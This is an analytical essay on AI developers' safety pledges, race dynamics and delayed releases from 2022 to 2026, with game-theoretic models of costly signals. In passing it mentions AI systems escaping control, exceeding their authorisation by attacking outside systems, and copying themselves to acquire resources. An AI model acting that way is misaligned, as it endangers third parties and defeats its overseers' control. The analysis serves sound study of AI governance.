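In October 2024, in a footnote to the second version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another leading developer crossed a capability threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI added a similar exception to its own framework in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It can then relax its safeguards in that area of risk only if:

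- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

A group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations on safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership takes the final decision.

The clause makes most sense for misuse. Suppose that terrorists have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe with a weakly protected model and a 1% chance with a strongly protected one. Once a rival has released a weakly protected model, they will use that one, and the danger is 10% whatever OpenAI does. Strict safeguards would then annoy OpenAI's customers without making anyone safer. The clause also makes strict safeguards less risky to adopt (in Askell and colleagues' terms, it lowers the developer's exposure), because a careful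 developer knows it can drop them if they become pointless.

The case is much weaker if the danger comes from the models themselves. Suppose a model with weak safeguards has a 10% chance of escaping its developer's control and causing a disaster, and one with strong safeguards has a 1% chance. If the risks are independent, one model of each kind gives a 10.9% chance of at least one disaster, and two models with weak safeguards give a 19% chance. OpenAI's first condition should prevent it from relaxing its safeguards here, but the company decides for itself whether the condition is met, while a rival is gaining customers by being less careful.

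Such a clause might also discourage rivals from cutting their safeguards, because they may gain less from doing so if OpenAI can respond in kind. But if every company adopts the same clause, one careless developer could lower the standard for the whole industry, since the others could reduce their safeguards until they are only slightly better than that developer's without breaking their promises.

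Rivals can also affect ordinary decisions under OpenAI's framework, because the safety group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence a decision without OpenAI invoking the exception or making a public announcement. One critic concluded in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

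### Anthropic drops its unilateral pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed its unilateral promise to pause. The revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the precautions the company plans to take on its own from more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide precautions, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

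Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
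| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| Competitors are close, and at least one lacks strong precautions | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from what the other promises leave out, and it describes the situation in which a race is most dangerous. Anthropic also does not promise to delay if it can't tell how careful its competitors are. If three close competitors are each independently 80% likely to have strong precautions, the chance that all three do is only 51%.

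Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Qi reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing. This argument reverses the position in the 2023 footnote, which Anthropic had already weakened in 2024. It also goes further than OpenAI's exception, which applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

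Kaplan's claim is stronger than the race models support. In Gan's model, the danger falls noticeably even when only one of three developers almost stops its capability research. But Gan assumes all three are equally careful. If the developer that pauses is much more careful than the ones that overtake it, pausing could increase the danger. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on Anthropic being safer than its rivals, which every developer has an incentive to believe about itself.

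Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. A lengthy laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Evidence this unclear was unlikely to persuade other companies or governments to act. American policy had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

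Anthropic added that a single company might be unable to implement the strongest safeguards. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described RAND's highest security standard for AI models as "currently not possible". This is an odd reason to withdraw a promise to pause, because the promise was meant for exactly the case in which Anthropic could not meet its own safety standards. The difficulty explains why the promise had become burdensome, but it does not show that the promise was a mistake.

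Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member contrasted the more flexible new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In Fearon's terms, Anthropic tied its hands in 2023, then released itself from the commitment when it began to constrain the company.

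The new policy does make Anthropic a good deal more open. The company promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to commission an outside review, about once a year, of its compliance with the main procedures. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve. Rivals can therefore learn more about what Anthropic is doing, but they have less assurance about its future conduct. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose, but any company can do that without a policy. The version in force from July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still includes an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

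In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who followed closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. He also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. In Anthropic's defence, it had warned from the start that the policy would change, and it announced the change openly before reaching the levels where the promise would have been hardest to keep, though a rival that had relied on the promise would have been just as exposed.

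The criticism grew in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement whose signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

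Withdrawing a pledge can therefore damage a company's reputation, in this case shortly before a planned share listing. It is unclear how much of the damage came from the withdrawal. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so they probably didn't all want Anthropic to restore its promise to pause. If critics punish companies for withdrawing promises but not for failing to make any, prudent companies may also promise less.

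### A pledge that depends on everyone

Anthropic made a conditional promise on 4 June 2026 (the date given in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark called for systems that would let developers verify that others around the world had really slowed down. If such systems existed, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

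This conditional pledge is more specific than Hassabis's answer at Davos because it requires verification. As Lawfare emphasised, a market leader was saying it would halt its most lucrative products if its competitors did too. But "we expect that we would" is a prediction about Anthropic's behaviour, and the company could be wrong without breaking its word.

The condition is also hard to meet. Favaro and Clark wrote that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions. A single refusal could release everyone else from the commitment. If Anthropic had six relevant rivals and each were independently 90% likely to join, the chance of all six joining would be about 53%. Leaving out the weaker rivals would improve those odds, but Anthropic has not defined how close to the frontier a developer must be to count.

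Even if every developer made the same pledge, they could all keep racing without breaking it, because each would be waiting for the others. Fudenberg and Koh's firms have this problem when both wait for confirmation before they stop. Han and colleagues' voluntary commitments avoid it by taking effect for both players as soon as both agree. Developers could similarly sign a pledge that took effect on a fixed date after the last of them had signed. They would also need to agree on what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would settle disputes. Favaro and Clark acknowledged that a credible pause would have to specify all three.

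They acknowledged that a pause would be hard to verify. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued might take the lead. The inspection arrangements for nuclear treaties took decades to build, which they thought was more time than AI developers had. They thought one company could pause immediately, but that this would be much less useful because it would mainly change who was in front.

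The pledge alone is close to cheap talk, because a developer that intended to race could safely make it as long as it expected the condition never to hold. Anthropic's offer to help build the verification systems could be more informative. A developer that would honour the pledge benefits if verification becomes possible, whereas an insincere one would then have to slow down or be exposed. Spending heavily on verification that rivals would accept could therefore distinguish sincere developers from insincere ones, but spending on research that never leads to a working system would not.

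### The "race to the top"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that voluntary restraint by one company can spread without any agreement, a process he calls the "Race to the Top". One company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity pushes others to match it. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

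Safety frameworks spread quickly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months of Anthropic's, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have done so. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* credited other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to follow.

Many developers, however, might have published frameworks even without Anthropic's example to imitate. Anthropic's policy drew on ideas that ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano were developing, and on emerging proposals from the British, European and American governments. The British government asked for such policies in 2023, and companies at the Seoul summit promised to write them in 2024.

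Copying a safety framework is also much easier than copying the conduct it describes. Writing one takes some staff time, but a reckless developer can do it as easily as a cautious one, so publishing a framework doesn't show which kind a developer is. Stopping a training run because safeguards aren't ready would be much stronger evidence of caution. If recruits and customers can't tell whether a company follows its framework, they will reward it just for having one, and competition will lead companies to publish more frameworks.

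The best evidence for Amodei's claim is a more demanding practice, the use of classifiers, which are separate AI models that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic developed its classifiers to meet its level 3 standard, and it reports that some other companies have since adopted similar defences against biological weapons. These defences take work to build and can inconvenience legitimate users, but they don't require a company to fall behind its rivals, and they may also protect it from scandal and lawsuits.

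The promise to pause is a harder test, and Anthropic withdrew that promise before it had to pause long enough to fall behind its competitors. In assessing the policy, Anthropic concluded that the thresholds had largely failed to create the consensus about risk that might have led other companies and governments to act. OpenAI added its exception for careless rivals six months after Anthropic added one. Exceptions can spread between competitors as easily as safeguards, though OpenAI may have reached the idea independently.

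Amodei accepts that his strategy contains a tension, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also accelerates the whole field. He maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He also argues that racing to the top while racing to superintelligence encourages others to do both, which is not worth doing if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Since Amodei concedes that a company can lead by example from second place, the strategy does not by itself justify trying to be first.

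## Delayed and hurried releases as signals, 2022 to mid-2026

Holding back a finished model is a sunk cost signal, so it can be harder to fake than a written pledge. Its effect on the race depends on whether rivals can see the cost, whether a developer indifferent to safety would have held the model back anyway, and whether rivals respond with restraint.

In its 2023 study of costly signals, CSET compared Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude with OpenAI's publication of a long safety report alongside GPT-4. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

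### Claude and ChatGPT

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a company of about 50 people, finished training a chatbot far more powerful than any Amodei had seen. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that Amodei knew releasing it could bring the company fame and fortune, but worried about the consequences. Amodei later said he had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. CSET concluded that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to provoke.

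Amodei said in February 2026 that the delay had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, NDTV reported. But a signal reveals something about its sender only through what the sender expected to lose when deciding, and in 2022 few people foresaw how popular chatbots would be. OpenAI itself launched ChatGPT quietly, as a "research preview". Even a reckless start-up might have held Claude back if it expected modest sales or lacked the chips to serve millions of users. There is no evidence that Anthropic had these motives, but a rival couldn't have ruled them out.

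Rivals couldn't see the sacrifice anyway, because Anthropic explained it only afterwards. In mid-November 2022, OpenAI heard a rumour that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. A Reuters report carried by Inside Retail cites four people who said that Altman immediately told staff to produce a competing product. OpenAI had at one point considered launching its assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, but it released ChatGPT within two weeks of Altman's order. An earlier account, Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, also reports that executives feared a rival would upstage them, and adds that they hoped an early release would bring useful feedback.

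OpenAI learned what Anthropic could do, but not that Anthropic was holding back. Amodei believes that "the world gained a few months", which is plausible if Anthropic would otherwise have released Claude publicly in the summer of 2022. But ChatGPT arrived more than three months ahead of OpenAI's tentative plan for March 2023. A public promise by Anthropic to let someone else go first might have calmed OpenAI, but it would also have confirmed that a powerful chatbot was possible, which could have started the same rush.

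Amodei has compared the decision to a prisoner's dilemma in which the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes responsible ones, according to *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024). If the comparison is right, rivals have no reason to copy one company's restraint, even when they can see it.

### GPT-4

OpenAI held GPT-4 back after finishing it. In the *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's dangers and safeguards, the company wrote that it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before launching the model in March 2023. One reason for the delay was "acceleration risk", its term for the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner.

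OpenAI also recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how different launch plans would affect this risk. They expected that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would reduce it. OpenAI did not say whether the forecasts had changed the launch date.

After six months of safety work, GPT-4 complied with requests for prohibited content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. But customers also want a better-behaved chatbot, so a developer that only pretended to care about safety would have done some of the same work. OpenAI also kept making the model more capable during that time. The Alignment Research Center found early versions ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources, but it had no access to the more capable version that OpenAI released. Caution therefore cost OpenAI less than six months of sales, and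 outsiders could not tell how much less.

CSET judged that researchers valued the system card, but that ChatGPT's enormous success overshadowed it as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety. By the time OpenAI described its caution in March, Google had already responded to ChatGPT by creating a "green lane" to move products through internal review more quickly.

Rivals did adopt the system card. In April 2025 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told TechCrunch (2025) that system cards were the industry's main tool for describing safety tests. As with safety frameworks, rivals were more willing to copy the document than to make the sacrifice, in this case delaying a release.

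### Hurried releases

Developers did not even have to publish a system card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, shortly after the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time it gave safety testers. The missing card doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped any tests, but competitors who wanted to know how carefully it was working had to rely on leaks, and employees with complaints are more likely to leak than those who think the testing went well.

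In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI after Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook ChatGPT on major benchmarks. Signal to Noise's *OpenAI Code Red + Claude 'Soul' Document*, summarising a report by The Information, describes a plan to devote as much computing power as possible to a model due the following week and to put off advertising, AI agents and other projects. Delaying advertising revenue is also a costly signal, but it signals determination to compete. The delay was brief: Fortune (2026) reported in February that advertisements had begun to appear in ChatGPT.

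These episodes are limited evidence of recklessness, because Google in 2022 and OpenAI in 2025 were each responding to a rival's success. In an assurance game, a cautious developer races whenever it expects its rival to race, so cautious and reckless developers alike would hurry after a competitor pulled ahead. A company that cut its testing when no rival was close behind would reveal much more about its priorities.

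Hurry seems to spread between rivals more easily than restraint. A launch is public and takes customers from competitors at once, whereas outsiders usually can't see a delay until the company chooses to mention it.

### When the first firm releases

In Qi's model of two firms, the first to release gets more of the market, so fear of coming second can lead a firm to launch earlier, even if neither has launched yet.

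In Qi's numerical example, taking a year as the unit of time, each year of development closes 63% of the remaining gap between a system's quality and the maximum. Firms discount future profit at about 10% a year. If the whole market is worth 1 at maximum quality, its value today when a firm releases after *t* years is

*V*(*t*) = e^(−0.1*t*) × (1 − e^(−*t*)).

This peaks at 0.715 after 2.4 years, when quality has reached 91% of the maximum. A firm with no rival would release then.

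Now suppose the first firm to release gets 70% of the market. A firm that lets its rival go first can still wait until 2.4 years and take the remaining 30%, which is worth 0.3 × 0.715, or 0.21. Going first is better once 0.7*V*(*t*) exceeds 0.21, which happens after 0.38 years, or less than five months, when quality is only 32%. If the first firm gets just 55% of the market, the first release comes at about one year, when quality is 65%.

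This part of the model is sound, and it fits the story that a rumour about a competitor's chatbot was enough to hasten ChatGPT's launch. But two of the preprint's stronger claims don't follow from this part.

Qi's model predicts that one firm will hurry its release and the other will release a better product much later. If both release after 0.38 years, they split the market and each gets a payoff of 0.15, but either could get 0.21 by waiting. Qi instead concludes that both firms release at the same early date, and treats November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released leading models within a fortnight, as a striking confirmation. That cluster of releases therefore needs another explanation.

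Qi also argues that a compulsory waiting period before release makes models worse because firms rush to submit them, but this rests on an algebra error. The waiting period reduces the value of going first and of going second in the same proportion, so firms finish development on the same date as they would without it. Their models reach the public later, with their quality unchanged.

### The Mythos delay

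The most costly delay on record began in February 2026, when Anthropic first had what it calls Mythos-class models. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April the company published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but did not release the model to the public. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

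General release followed in June, once Anthropic had stronger safeguards against hacking. In October Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was replying to Nathan Calvin, a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI, and listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*).

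For the first two months, rivals saw no restraint by Anthropic that they could reciprocate. On 5 March, OpenAI published its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) for its first general-purpose model with safeguards designed for a high level of hacking ability. OpenAI had no public sign that Anthropic was holding back a stronger model.

After 7 April the signal was much clearer than Claude's had been in 2022. Anthropic named a specific danger, and other companies could test the model, including Google, a direct competitor. Under the early-warning model, a warning is most convincing when a rival can verify it, and Google had at least some means of doing so.

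How much Anthropic gave up is harder to judge, because nobody outside the company knows how far ahead it was. In October it said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos, so a four-month hold would have used up roughly half of its lead over that rival in that skill. Its lead over OpenAI or Google may have been shorter.

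A less scrupulous company could also have had reasons to wait:

- **Computing power.** Mythos was large and expensive to run, and Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*. If selling Mythos had meant selling less of its other models, the delay would have cost little.
- **Copying.** The same report noted that limited access would make it harder for Chinese developers to train cheaper models on Mythos's answers.
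- **Legal and political exposure.** An attack carried out with Mythos could have brought lawsuits or government intervention. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, The Next Web reported. When the company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, the government restricted it within days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.
- **Publicity.** A model too dangerous to sell attracts attention. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, recalls that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and released it six months later, and is still unsure whether that was a marketing gimmick.

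Romero nevertheless thinks that Anthropic must have had a good reason to forgo so much revenue in 2026. The company certainly wanted the money. Fortune quoted Amodei as trying to sustain tenfold growth, and in May Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem* described the company as racing to get Mythos ready for the market. Amodei's explanation also fits the timing, because the hold ended when the safeguards were ready. That evidence would be stronger if outsiders could see whether Anthropic had also acquired more chips by June.

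Safety was probably a real reason for the delay, but the delay restricted customers, while Anthropic's own staff could use Mythos throughout. A reckless developer that expected to win by automating AI research might also give up four months of sales while it used its best model to build the next one. The firms that Fudenberg and Koh describe have a similar advantage when they develop capabilities long before deploying them. The delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic would give up revenue to keep a hacking tool away from strangers, but weak evidence that it would slow its research. Its later delay of pretraining bears more directly on the question of research.

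Anthropic was also ahead, which made it easier to wait. Holding Mythos back therefore doesn't show what the company would do in a close race, where its revised safety policy may not require a delay.

Rivals' response was limited. Within days of the announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was completing a security product for selected partners. OpenAI had already started a pilot programme to give such tools to defenders first, so Anthropic's example may have reinforced this approach without inspiring it. No rival is publicly known to have held back a general-purpose model in response.

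### Gaps in the record

Anthropic made two of these three delays, and most of the evidence about all three comes from the companies themselves. Amodei chose the nine decisions on his list. If a developer held back one model in twenty for safety and rushed the rest, it could describe the one delay truthfully and still give a false impression of how it usually behaves.

Decisions that went the other way are harder to find. In mid-February 2025, for example, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was days from release, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that, without the right safeguards, the model could help people create biological weapons. The public learned of this from a profile in Bloomberg Businessweek. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar warnings there have been, or how often they led to a delay.

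Critics' evidence also has a selection problem. The blog Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 kept appearing close to product launches or financing events, though it concedes that it can't prove the timing was deliberate. Anthropic had so many of both that year that almost any announcement would have fallen near one.

In every case, it is unknown when the developer would have released the model if safety had not been a concern. Developers could make this easier to establish by giving an outside auditor their planned launch dates in advance, along with the dates on which training and testing finished. A rival could then learn of a delay in time to respond, and could compare it with all the launches that went ahead on schedule.

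## The slowdown pledges of September to December 2026

In autumn 2026, the leaders of four rival developers endorsed a slowdown on the same day. By December, two of the companies had reported interrupting their own training for safety reasons. The promises varied widely in their conditions and in the consequences of breaking them.

### Four endorsements in a day

Amodei began the episode on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that developers should improve capabilities slowly enough for work on preventing harm to keep up. He cited the growing speed of AI-run research and an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

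Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026, he believed, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
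3. Democratic governments seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which would let outsiders check a slowdown but does not require one.

Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the other leaders replied within nine hours. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and, TheWrap reported, made a specific commitment to admit outside evaluators.

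More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter. Their signatures couldn't bind any company, though developers that compete for researchers have some reason to care what researchers think.

Two months later, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out. Without an agreed rate of progress, a developer can endorse pacing and continue as before without clearly breaking its word.

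Altman made one decision that day with a more definite cost, telling *Fortune* that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because its safety work made it a bad time to go public. Postponing the listing removed a deadline that had given OpenAI a reason to hurry. But by the end of the month, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors instead, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A company with safety problems might also want to avoid the disclosures that a listing requires, whether or not it wanted to slow down.

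### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, gives each company four tasks:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend) during training and use, and make sure they don't hack other systems in unintended ways;
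- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the controls and getting problems fixed.

The signatories promised to do this whether or not the law required it, with no exception for cases where rivals are careless. In that respect the promise is firmer than the companies' own safety frameworks. But Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or single method of testing, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and still comply.

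The accord has no penalties because a president and six executives cannot create a fine by signing a statement, and Trump did not want Congress to create one. He had resisted calls for new safety rules and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later.

The accord sets no limit on the pace of development because it treats safety as each company's responsibility for its own technology. The four tasks concern what happens inside a company, so a developer could complete all of them while racing. A limit would have required the signatories to agree on how to measure progress and who would judge violations. It would also have conflicted with the president's aims. Basu summarised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei signed but called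 the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

Audits could in principle help rivals trust each other, which matters in an assurance game. But under the accord, a company's auditors report to a committee of its own board, and the accord does not require the company to share the findings with competitors. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they could use those meetings to arrange to exchange audit results. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

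### Anthropic's delay

In the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed the most concrete slowdown of the autumn, a delay in pretraining a new frontier model. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company wanted stronger safeguards against theft of its intellectual property, including the model's weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

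Amodei gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He wrote that Anthropic had moved pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would also use the time to improve the model's alignment. No safety incident had prompted the decision. If the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, it would wait longer.

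Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers got better at detecting misuse, according to Constantin's (2026) *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It had moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability researchers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that Anthropic had postponed full internal use of one frontier model.

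The essay also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security research is exempt. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He wanted Congress to require every company at the frontier to wait 60 to 90 days.

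This rule addresses the weakness of the Mythos delay, which still let Anthropic's staff use the model in their research. It requires a wait before internal use, which directly slows the feedback from new models into research.

How much a waiting period slows capability research depends on how often new models appear. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. If models that advance the frontier finished training at that interval, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of capability research for 29% of the time before its successor arrived. Researchers could still use the previous model, so research would slow by less than that. A 60-day wait would be longer than the interval, so researchers would always be working with a model at least one generation old. The difference in strength between the legal proposal's 60-day wait and the voluntary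 rule's 14-day wait is therefore greater than the ratio of their lengths.

Amodei called a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### OpenAI's proposal

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, its president. They proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence could become. They argued that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were too far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

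Under the proposal, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can see and understand what a model is doing.

OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so lower is better. A numerical threshold would be much easier to check than a general promise to pace development, but developers would need a common test to tell whether a rival had crossed it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity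 differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling the limits "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. The proposal sets no number, date or penalty. Amodei, by contrast, wanted government agencies or licensed auditors to test models, and a regulator that could block dangerous ones.

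OpenAI also disclosed that in September it had interrupted the training and testing of its strongest models to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost". It complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. A developer in an assurance game faces this problem, although one in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same complaint. OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity over time is a more useful response, because rivals will learn something about its progress that it could have kept secret.

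### Sorting the promises

The table separates unilateral actions from promises that depend on rivals or on a law, and classifies each by how it might inform a rival.

| Promise or action | What it depends on | Kind of signal |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorse pacing | Coordination that nobody had defined | Cheap talk |
| Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit outside evaluators | Unilateral | Weak tying of hands, since evaluators could expose a broken promise |
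| Amodei proposes limits on progress across companies and countries | Rivals and governments | Cheap talk until others agree |
| OpenAI postpones its share listing | Unilateral | Sunk cost, reduced by private fundraising |
| OpenAI pauses some training in September | Unilateral | Sunk cost |
| Six companies sign the White House accord | Unilateral, since each company promises to act whatever the law requires | Mostly cheap talk, with only reputation at stake |
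| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks | Unilateral | Sunk cost |
| Anthropic pauses general releases of new frontier models | Unilateral | Sunk cost for as long as it lasts |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait | Unilateral | Small sunk cost with each new model |
| Amodei asks Congress for a 60- to 90-day wait | Law | Cheap talk now, tying hands if enacted |
| OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence | Shared industry standards | Cheap talk |

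No developer made a binding commitment to slow down. Anthropic can end its 14-day experiment or resume general releases whenever it likes, and the measures that would slow the whole industry need a law or an agreement. Lobbying for a law uses resources, but a company that expected the lobbying to fail could ask for one with little risk of having to slow down.

Anthropic's prospectus gives further reason to doubt that it would slow much alone. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as committing the company to outside evaluators but treating other pacing measures as worthwhile only if the whole industry adopts them. He also says recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, is the core of the business plan. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to rivals without it. A 60- to 90-day limit on recursive self-improvement would therefore restrict something Anthropic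 considers essential to its survival, so the request to Congress deserves more attention than ordinary cheap talk. The risk of losing to rivals also explains why the company would want the limit to bind everyone.

### Testing the six-week delay

The six-week delay was a real sacrifice if, as Amodei wrote, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up almost half of a three-month lead. It also held up the development of a new model, whereas Anthropic's earlier delays had held back finished ones. Rivals learned about it in time to respond, because the prospectus appeared before the November date on which pretraining would otherwise have started, if that date had been fixed by then.

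The prospectus is also better evidence than a blog post, because a company that misleads investors there risks legal liability. For this reason Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scornful of the announcement, accepts that Anthropic probably moved something.

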